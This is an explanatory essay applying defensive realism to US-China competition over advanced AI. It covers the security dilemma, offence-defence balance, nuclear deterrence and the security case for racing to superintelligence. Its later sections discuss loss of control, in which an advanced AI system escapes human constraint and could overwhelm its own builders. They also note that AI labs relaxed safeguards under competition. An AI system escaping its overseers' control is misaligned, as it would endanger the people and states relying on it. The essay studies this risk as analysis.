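# Defensive realism as a model of how states compete over AI

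## States, security and the AI race: the background

Defensive realism is a theory of international politics which holds that states mainly want to survive, and that moderate policies often make them more secure than bids for dominance do. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz laid its foundations in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Writers on AI now use the theory to ask whether the United States and China must race to build superhuman AI or would both be safer holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies it most explicitly. Its title alludes to a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the United States fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI.

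### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. A firm can sue a supplier who breaks a contract, but a government whose treaty partner cheats has no court that can enforce a ruling. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, as a result, a cooperative policy that works well if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Even states that are all content with what they have can therefore end up worse off than they need to be. Cooperation is also harder because no government can bind its successors, so a rival's peaceful intentions today are weak evidence of its intentions in ten years.

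This leads to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Within a country, as Jervis points out, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others.

Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer the country, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The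 Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Both sides' fears were real, and each side's ships made the other more afraid. But Jervis grants that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, so the rivalry was not purely a misunderstanding. Real cases are often mixed in this way, which is one reason governments find it hard to tell a frightened rival from a greedy one. In his theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology and geography.

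### Realism and its two branches

Realists explain competition between states by their circumstances more than by their ideology or the character of their leaders. States under anarchy must look after themselves, and the power to wage war is their means of doing so. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, reduces the picture to five assumptions: the system is anarchic, great powers have some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states seek to survive, and they calculate rationally how to do it. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, a long review of Mearsheimer's main book, judged that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with this list. A wish to conquer appears nowhere on it. (An older realist, Hans Morgenthau, did assume a natural human urge to dominate; Waltz and Mearsheimer both dropped it.)

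Defensive and offensive realists disagree over how much power a state needs to be safe. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* frames this as a question of whether states "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. Waltz thought they should, because a state that has balanced against a dangerous opponent is secure enough, and the other great powers will gang up on it if it grabs for more. Mearsheimer replies that nobody can say how much power is enough, especially for the future, so a great power does best to achieve hegemony while it can. Snyder restates the disagreement in economic terms, supposing that each increment of power makes it somewhat more likely that a state's core interests will go unchallenged. For a defensive realist, the increments bring diminishing returns and stop being worth pursuing well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer's states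 seem to enjoy increasing returns, so they always seek more power. In a criticism that matters for AI, Snyder adds that aggressiveness follows from the five assumptions only with an unstated sixth, that great powers value security very highly. According to Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* (2000), offensive realists think anarchy strongly favours expansion, while defensive realists think it does so only under certain conditions.

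Defensive and offensive realism both start from fear. A security seeker wants to keep what it has and values extra power only as protection. Mearsheimer's great powers behave much more aggressively, but their ultimate motive is still survival. A hegemonic motive is a wish for more dominance than safety requires, for reasons such as status, wealth or ideology. Snyder observes that a state that expands in order to be safe may look almost exactly like one that expands because it wants to.

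### What the race would be for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds them. The arguments about a race mainly concern ASI. Katzke and Futerman distinguish the two because the advantage from AGI might go to whichever state spreads it best through its economy, which need not be the state that built it first. If AGI spread gradually, as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals could probably keep up militarily.

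ASI might be different because it could give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals, including nuclear powers, could no longer defend themselves or deter attack. Other writings, including *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), use "decisive strategic advantage" for much the same thing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance might have a cyberweapon able to wreck a rival's critical infrastructure, but the rival could still respond with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in the full sense, because it would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its owner's will.

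The case for expecting AI to give one state a decisive advantage has two steps. First, AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers can help to build better systems, which do the work better still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, as is common, and notes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could then arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. Second, some analysts fear that ASI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays did much to popularise the argument, holds that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

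Both steps have to hold. If progress were gradual, Katzke and Futerman argue, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see the danger early and interfere. The nuclear step sets a very high bar. In their example, the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major American city to do it. If so, destroying most of a rival's launchers is not enough, since a few surviving launchers would still deter an attack. Nobody has built an ASI, so both steps are untested, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts are much less worried. The arguments about racing require only that governments might come to believe that both steps hold.

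The other danger specific to AI is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what an advanced AI system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus on a definition. Some writers reserve the term for superintelligence, while RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. It matters to defensive realism, a theory built on states' pursuit of survival, because a state that won the AI race could still have its security destroyed by its own system.

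### Two games

Game theory can be used to classify the problem two such states face. Each state chooses to cooperate (here, to refrain from building ASI) or to defect (to race for it), and each ranks the four possible results. In the tables below, 4 is the best result and 1 the worst, with A's ranking first and B's second. The games are generic, and which one fits AI is disputed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates. Its second choice is mutual cooperation, its third is mutual defection, and its last is to cooperate while the other defects.

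| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only stable outcome is mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. A promise to cooperate does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. Jervis notes that this holds for a single play. If the players expect to meet again indefinitely, defection is no longer the only rational choice.

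A trust dilemma ranks outcomes the same way as a prisoner's dilemma, except that the top two are swapped. Each side most prefers mutual cooperation, and its second choice is to defect while the other cooperates. The older name is the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, though he would prefer the stag.

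| Trust dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to cooperate if B cooperates, but still does best to defect if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Doubt can still keep them from it. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and not just ranks, and *p* is the probability A assigns to B cooperating, then cooperation is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and defection is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Cooperation is worth more only if *p* is above one half. Even if A wants the stag most, it will go after the rabbit if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, and if A voices its suspicion, B has more reason to defect as well.

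### Rational and well-informed states

Anyone who uses these games to predict what governments will do makes two assumptions. The rationality assumption is that a state weighs the likely results of its options and picks the one that best serves its aims. The good-information assumption is that a state has roughly accurate beliefs about the technology and about its rival's progress and aims. These beliefs need not be certain. Realists insist that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and the trust dilemma depends on that uncertainty.

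In their section on defensive realism, Katzke and Futerman say that the argument that the United States must race assumes states are to some extent rational and understand ASI's strategic implications. A state lacking either quality would not necessarily be moved to race. A government that has never considered that ASI might disarm it has no security reason to build ASI first, and one that has considered this but cannot turn the thought into policy may do nothing. Without these assumptions, the argument that states must race fails, though they might still race because of a false alarm or for prestige. Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions to criticise advocates of racing on the advocates' own terms, without arguing that the assumptions are true.

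Realists disagree about the first assumption, that states are rational. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer said that Waltz explicitly does not assume this. Waltz holds that anarchy explains the outcomes of international politics, but that explaining why a state behaves foolishly requires a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer called this an escape hatch, since foolish conduct could then never count against the theory. Katzke and Futerman include rationality in their model, so their version of defensive realism predicts more than Waltz's and is easier to refute. Assuming that states are rational does not determine what they want, since a state that seeks dominance can be as rational as one that only wants to be left alone.

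People who disagree about the AI race tend to disagree about what states want, how well they reason, or how much they know. Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint makes states that fear for their survival more secure, because the race itself is the greater danger. Aschenbrenner starts from much the same fear but concludes that states must win the race to be secure. Others hold that states want dominance, either for its own sake or, as Mearsheimer argues, because it is the surest form of safety, and that they would not stop at parity even if a rival offered it. The remaining position is that governments reason badly or know too little, and so may race, or fail to race, for reasons that a payoff table leaves out.

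## What defensive realism predicts about technology races

Suppose a state wants only to be safe, reasons well and knows roughly where it stands. Defensive realists still have no single answer to whether it should race for a new technology. Their advice depends on what the technology does for attackers and defenders, and on what each side can learn about the other. For work later than Waltz's and Jervis's, Charles Glaser, himself a leading defensive realist, has pointed readers to three titles: his own *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) and Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire*. (Jack Snyder is not the Snyder who reviewed Mearsheimer's book.)

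### Balancing against power

Waltz's central claim is that states balance against power. When one state pulls ahead, the others build up their strength or form alliances, whether or not the leader has threatened anyone. Waltz held that states care first about keeping their position in the system and only then about improving it. He also expected rivals to copy the military innovations of the most capable state, since those that fail to copy risk defeat.

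For a technology race, this means followers will chase a leader, and a bid for a very large lead will bring more opposition. A government can't infer from this how hard to chase, or whether a leader can safely stop. Jervis's article is more useful here because he asks when arming for safety frightens other states badly and when it hardly frightens them.

### Jervis's two variables

Jervis divides the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, the state that strikes first has an advantage.

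The relative cost of attack and defence largely determines whether an arms race settles down. To illustrate Jervis's reasoning with hypothetical numbers, suppose defence is so cheap that each side needs to add only half of what its rival has just added. If A adds 100 units, B adds 50, then A adds 25, and the additions eventually total about 200. If each side had to add 120 units for every 100, every round would be larger than the last and the race would have no natural end. Any advantage from striking first matters most in a crisis, when it may lead even a government that does not want war to attack because it expects to be attacked.

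Jervis also asks how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of the argument over ASI is likewise about how much a state would lose by coming second.

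His other main variable is whether others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns come close, as did Russia's railway gauge, which was wider than its neighbours' and so hampered any invading army's supplies. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognise some weapons as clearly one or the other, even without a fine line between them. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon, though he grants that the distinction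 was impossible to draw for some periods and some forces.

If states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, those that are content with what they have can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons. A ban on those weapons is also an obvious treaty for them to sign.

### The four cases

Combining the two variables gives four cases.

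| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars. | A security dilemma exists, but states can often all be secure at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. States can defend themselves without alarming others. |

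When the offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and behave like them, because attacking is the best way to keep what they have. Jervis thinks that no period fits this description completely, but that Europe before the First World War came close.

He thinks most of history fits the case where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Fortifications and obstacles usually made attack harder than defence, but the mobile armies that supported the fortifications could also invade. States in this position can respond slowly to a rival's build-up. They can infer little about the rival's intentions from the type of weapons it buys. They can infer more from the amount, though a state may also buy a lot of weapons because it is afraid.

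If the offence has the advantage but offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, a peaceful state can buy arms that threaten nobody. It must still watch its neighbours closely, and if the advantage is large enough, it may attack first. In Jervis's hypothetical example, two nuclear powers rely on missile submarines, and techniques for hunting submarines become very effective. Each could show goodwill by not hunting the other's submarines. But each would be tempted to seek more protection than deterrence provides, and would find it hard to believe that its own programme looked threatening.

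The remaining case, in which defence has the advantage and everyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, is the safest. Jervis claims that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been in this case if its leaders had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, but the generals expected quick, decisive offensives, so they planned and mobilised as if they were in the most dangerous case. Leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance can therefore matter more than the balance itself.

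Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither side can protect its cities, so a force that can only retaliate against cities is in effect defensive, because it is useful only for answering an attack. A system that protected a state's own cities would be offensive, because it would free that state to attack. Jervis classes both submarine-hunting and missile shields for cities as offensive. By his reasoning, an AI-designed missile shield would be among the most threatening things a state could build, even if its builders sincerely meant it as protection.

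In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argued that war becomes more likely when conquest is easy, partly because states then have more to gain from striking first and more to fear from falling behind. A state that expects a rival to overtake it sees only a limited time to act. Like Jervis, he gave great weight to belief. He thought that conquest had rarely been easy in modern times, but that leaders had often imagined it was. A race for ASI could produce the same fear without any ASI existing, if one government came to expect that its rival could soon disarm it.

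### When a security seeker should cooperate

Glaser turned these ideas into a theory of how states choose between competition and cooperation. In *Realists as Optimists* he objected to treating competition as the prudent option, because a state that arms may lose the arms race or convince a peaceful rival that it has aggressive plans. Cooperation is risky too, but he argued that under a wide range of conditions, self-interest alone would lead even a state that trusts nobody to choose it.

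Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), sorts the relevant conditions into three groups. The first is the state's motives, meaning whether it wants security or is "greedy", his word for wanting to expand for reasons other than security. The second is material and covers what the state can do militarily, which depends on its power relative to its rival's and on the offence-defence balance. An outline of the theory published by George Washington University (2012) explains that a weaker state can defend itself against a stronger one when great distances separate them or when it has capable nuclear forces. The third is information, above all what the state knows about its rival's motives.

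The best policy for a security seeker depends on how safe its deterrent is and what it believes about its rival's motives. If its deterrent is safe and it thinks the rival is probably also a security seeker, it should seek limits on both sides, because it has little to lose if it is wrong and an arms race might turn the rival hostile. If its deterrent is failing and the rival looks greedy, it should compete hard. The mixed cases are harder. A state with a safe deterrent that cannot tell what its rival wants can risk trying restraint. If the rival seems friendly but the deterrent is weak, the state may arm even though it does not really suspect the rival, because one mistake about the rival's motives could be fatal.

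### Costly signals

A government cannot prove its good intentions by announcing them, since a greedy government would make the same announcement. The standard answer in this literature is a costly signal, an action that a security seeker can accept but that would be a much greater sacrifice for a greedy state. For example, a state that does not plan to conquer anyone loses little by giving up the weapons needed for conquest.

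Such a signal can change whether a state should cooperate. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is a security seeker. A security seeker would give up a certain offensive weapon with probability 0.8, and a greedy state with probability 0.2. If B gives it up, A's estimate should rise to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73 per cent. In the trust dilemma set out earlier, cooperation was A's best choice only if A thought B more likely than not to cooperate. If security seekers cooperate and greedy states do not, A should now cooperate. If both types were equally likely to give up the weapon, A's estimate would stay at 40 per cent.

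The naval treaties between the wars show both the method and its limits. In 1922, as Jervis recounts, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan would be too weak to defeat the American fleet far from Japanese waters, and the American fleet would lack protected bases from which to attack Japan. Each side gave up some ability to attack and kept most of its ability to defend. But the exact ratio still mattered a great deal. In 1930 Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 60, and its spokesman said the American refusal looked like an attempt to keep open the option of attacking.

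Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that a state with an established reputation can easily reassure others. Foreign audiences, he writes, can nearly always find some action or statement that fits what they already suspect. Racing hard may make reassurance more difficult, but restraint will not necessarily improve opinion much. In the calculation above, an observer who thinks a greedy state would make the same gesture has little reason to change its estimate.

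### Does AI favour attackers?

AI has many uses, and whether it favours attack or defence has to be assessed separately for each. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In its simple model of a ground invasion, the attacker has the advantage when both sides have few troops, because it can slip through gaps in the defender's line. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, further growth on both sides favours defence. The balance shifts in a similar way for cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. As both search more intensively, the defender comes to find and repair most of the flaws the attacker could have used.

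If AI mainly multiplies what people already do, it might help attackers at first and defenders later. That should somewhat reassure a state that seeks only security, provided it survives the early phase and keeps investing. But the pattern describes growth on both sides, so a state whose rival has a far better system for finding flaws cannot count on the defensive phase arriving in time.

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same 2025 collection, guesses that AI would favour the defender in conventional war once more than one state has it. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. He thinks drones already show signs of this. He adds that if each side can penetrate the other's military software, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which should make governments slower to start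 one. He worries about a large imbalance, in which one state could remove every intruder from its own systems and at the same time disable its rival's command network. That state might gain a great deal, at least in the short run.

Nuclear deterrence matters most, because a state must escape its rival's deterrent to gain a decisive military advantage. Fearon argues that "AGI", which he uses loosely to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence, is unlikely to make this possible. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or build a nearly perfect defence against those that remained.

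A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Even with superb analysis, success would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. An ASI might calculate that the strike would succeed, but its owners would have no good way to check the estimate. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

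The defender would also respond, and Fearon lists many ways it could. It could further isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, use more decoys, or choose routes and times at random so that intelligence could not predict them. It could move missile submarines into large inland lakes, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Against a very good missile shield, it could use weapons that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles and smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory in advance. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence, so states already behave somewhat like this.

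North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

Fearon makes a strong argument against expecting a lead in AI to turn smoothly into control over other nuclear powers, but it has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could covertly control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he regards the idea as fanciful. His countermeasures also take time, and he says how much depends on political and organisational circumstances. If ASI arrived quickly, a slow bureaucracy might not finish them in time. The attacker would also need time, since somebody has to build whatever weapons the system designs, but nobody knows which side would take longer.

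Some of the countermeasures would also alarm rivals. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A government that discovered nuclear devices hidden in its cities would be very unlikely to see them as defensive. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could involve costly arms racing and new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI somewhat improves its chances of success, but he is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

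### Can a rival tell a military project from a civilian one?

For AI models themselves, the answer is mostly no. In the collection's last chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into it when its civilian and military uses look nearly the same and it is deeply embedded in both sectors. Nuclear power is easier to control because it occupies a narrow niche. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's conventional forces, but an inspector who examined an advanced AI model closely enough to know its purpose might learn military and commercial secrets. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it is complying with the treaty.

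In one of Jervis's examples, railways near a border alarmed neighbours more when they had no commercial value, because only a military purpose could then explain them. A large data centre nearly always has commercial value, so other states can infer little about a government's intentions from its construction. Not building one is an expensive way to signal restraint, for a security seeker as much as for a greedy state.

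States have a better chance of seeing what a rival does with its models than what those models can do, because some uses require physical equipment. A system for tracking submarines needs sensors at sea, and a missile shield needs interceptors. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI deliberately recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or follow distinct safety protocols. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. Vaynman and Volpe believe the leaders would want this because each gains from seeing what the others have deployed. This remains a proposal, and it would help less against a secret effort to build ASI than against the weapons that come after it.

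AI models therefore belong in the row of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive weapons look alike. The column depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, which is uncertain. If Fearon is right about deterrence, defence has the advantage in the way that matters most, and two security seekers could both be safe at roughly equal strength. If ASI could disarm a nuclear power, they would be in the doubly dangerous case, where even a peaceful state has reason to get ahead. A government has to choose its policy without knowing which case it is in, and a mistake in either direction could do great harm.

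Mueller stresses that deterrence and stability depend less on the actual rate of progress than on what decision-makers believe about it. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is already nervous. He also notes that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investment.

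### Five predictions

If a well-protected deterrent can survive, as Fearon argues, and a government believes that it can, defensive realism predicts the following about a security seeker that reasons well and is reasonably well informed.

| What the state should do | Why | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Match a rival's build-up but not exceed it | A large lead adds little safety and provokes balancing | It keeps extending its lead for military reasons after its own leaders judge it safe |
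| Protect its nuclear deterrent before looking for ways to disarm its rival | A safe deterrent buys time and threatens nobody's cities by surprise | It pays for submarine-hunting while leaving known weaknesses in its own command systems |
| Accept limits that bind both sides and that it can verify | It loses nothing it needs and gains a less frightened rival | It rejects a limit although it could detect cheating in time to respond |
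| Offer restraint that it can afford, and extend it if the rival reciprocates | Restraint tests the rival's motives at low risk | It never runs such a test, or ignores a rival's costly concession |
| Compete harder when it thinks attackers are gaining the advantage, and ease off when it thinks they are not | The danger of falling behind depends on the offence-defence balance | Its effort follows elections, lobbying or prestige, whatever its leaders believe about attack and defence |

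Some of these predictions reveal more about a state's motives than others. A state that is behind will try to catch up whether it wants safety or dominance, so the first prediction is a weak test of followers. It is a much better test of a leader, because states seeking security and states seeking hegemony should act differently once they have enough AI to be secure. But a government may also build more AI because its companies profit from it, and an outside observer would have to distinguish that from a military effort. Spending on submarine-hunting and missile defence is better evidence because it has fewer commercial explanations.

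The predictions also weaken if the assumption about deterrence is false. In Jervis's doubly dangerous case, a state that seeks only security tries to get ahead, refuses limits that would leave it exposed, and may consider a preventive attack. Racing therefore counts against defensive realism only if the government believed it could safely have held back. An observer who does not know what leaders believed cannot tell whether a race refutes the theory or confirms it.

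### How hard the theory is to test

A further difficulty is that Glaser's theory is prescriptive. He describes it as "a theory of what states should do to achieve their goals". If a government ignores it and races, he can say that the government made a mistake and the theory still holds. The table above gives predictions only if one also assumes that states act rationally and have good information. A failed prediction might mean that the theory is wrong, that the state wanted dominance, or that one of these assumptions does not hold.

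In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), Mearsheimer argues that defensive realists look at history and see great powers behaving in ways their theory calls reckless. He says neither Waltz nor Glaser tries to explain this conduct, since Waltz claims to explain only outcomes and Glaser falls back on prescribing what states should do. Mearsheimer had already concluded in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that the greatest virtue of Waltz's theory is also normative, in that it explains how the world should work. Copeland (2011) thinks Glaser's book extends Glaser's earlier work well, but that arguments from within its own rationalist framework could undermine its empirical value.

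Mearsheimer also doubts that the advice is sound for the first state to follow it. Glaser prescribes a strategy for a state facing a rational adversary, but by his own account reckless states have been common. Such states are harder to deter, and allies may not arrive in time. A rational state surrounded by them might do better to become much stronger than anyone else, and might even consider preventive war. For AI, the case for restraint therefore depends on how the rival reasons as well as on what it wants. Mearsheimer concedes, though, that going on the offensive would probably make reckless rivals feel more threatened and act more aggressively, a drawback Glaser would also recognize.

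Defensive realism can still be tested, but a test needs more than a record of who built what. One approach is to add a theory of error. Without one, any result can be explained by saying that the government erred. Jack Snyder and Van Evera both add one, Mearsheimer explains, by combining a realist account of prudent conduct with an account of reckless conduct based on domestic politics. Jack Snyder expects foolish expansion especially from political systems in which powerful interest groups trade favours, and more sensible policy from democracies and unified oligarchies. His claim can be checked because he specifies in advance which governments will go wrong.

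Another approach is to establish a government's motives and beliefs from evidence other than the conduct under test, such as internal documents or earlier decisions. If we infer that a state was greedy or mistaken from the fact that it raced, no race can count as evidence against the theory. The theory's prescriptions can also be judged by their results. Glaser's examples of misguided policy include Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, all of which started wars that destroyed them. These cases support him, but a sample of only failed expansionists will always suggest that expansion fails. A fair test would include states that sought dominance and became safer. There are no results of either kind for ASI yet, so for now the evidence has to come from what governments believe and how they act on those beliefs.

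## The security argument for racing, and the reply that it defeats itself

Defensive realism makes its best case for restraint when a well-protected nuclear deterrent can survive. People who want the United States to race for ASI usually expect that it will not. Their argument is still a defensive one, because it appeals to what would happen to a country that came second, and nobody in it has to want an empire. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

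1. The first state to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage over every state that lacks it.
2. ASI may be possible soon, and a rival may build it.
3. No state that wants to survive can accept being at such a rival's mercy.
4. States cannot rely on an agreement to stop the rival.
5. Therefore a state that can build ASI should build it first.

Advocates of racing often leave the premise about agreements unstated, but their conclusion depends on it. Without it, a frightened government might do better to negotiate than to build. Katzke and Futerman report that some advocates admit a race would be very harmful, and favour one only because they think cooperation is so unlikely that an American victory is the best outcome left.

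### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the security argument for racing at length in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He expected states with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't", and he feared that the technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also argued that racing need not be reckless, because a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety, for example through extra work on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A country that is two years ahead, say, can stop for six months at the most dangerous stage and still finish first, which a country with a one-month lead can't do. Washington would then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime, so on this view racing is a way to make superintelligence safe as well as a way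 to win.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took a similar position in November 2024, when it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The premise of a decisive advantage is weaker for AGI than for ASI, so the conclusion about military survival also depends on the claim that AGI would quickly lead to ASI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman thought the recommendation had not yet influenced policy much. Most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing for ASI.

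Two people whom Katzke and Futerman cite on the racing side have since put more weight on restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about the pace. Altman had shifted his emphasis before. In 2023 he and two colleagues discussed an international agency to govern superintelligence, and in 2024 he argued in the Washington Post that a democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. These views are compatible, since a country can slow down and still try to stay ahead.

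### Granting the premises

Katzke and Futerman make what they call an internal critique. They grant that ASI would be decisive and that states are rational, and ask what a state should expect if it races. They find three dangers. A rival may attack before the project is finished. If no rival attacks, the state may lose control of the system it has built. If it keeps control, the few people who command the system may use it to overpower their own country. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to win in any sense its citizens would recognise.

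The more firmly advocates of racing believe that ASI would bring a decisive advantage, the more reason they have to expect a desperate rival and a worse outcome if control is lost. The critique is much weaker against someone who holds these premises less firmly. A government that expects ASI to bring a large but survivable advantage has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear that a rival would go to war over its project.

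### Why a sudden advantage and loss of control go together

If AI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be more serious almost by definition, because a system that could overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could also overwhelm those of the state that built it.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the assumption makes a loss of control more likely, because a decisive lead would probably require rapid AI progress. To be decisive, an ASI would have to beat today's armies and whatever AI systems other states had by then, whether those states acted alone or in coalition. Gradual progress would let rivals keep up or interfere, so a decisive lead is most plausible in an intelligence explosion.

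The same speed would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on one orders of magnitude stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that if automation made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Researchers would then have one year instead of ten to find and fix the faults in their methods. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety work.

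The argument shows that the risk is higher if ASI is decisive than if it is not, but not how high it is. Katzke and Futerman first say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but later in the same discussion they conclude that the probability is high. That conclusion requires a further premise about how hard ASI is to control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang supply one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let automated AI research run at full speed. Nobody has been able to test that premise or the more hopeful one behind Aschenbrenner's plan, which is that much of the extra research effort could go into alignment during the intelligence explosion.

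There is some evidence that competition leads to less care. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also notes that by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He grants that practice may explain part of the change, but argues that if it explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. His evidence concerns firms competing for customers. A government project might be more careful because it had no customers to lose, or less careful because it thought the country's survival was at stake.

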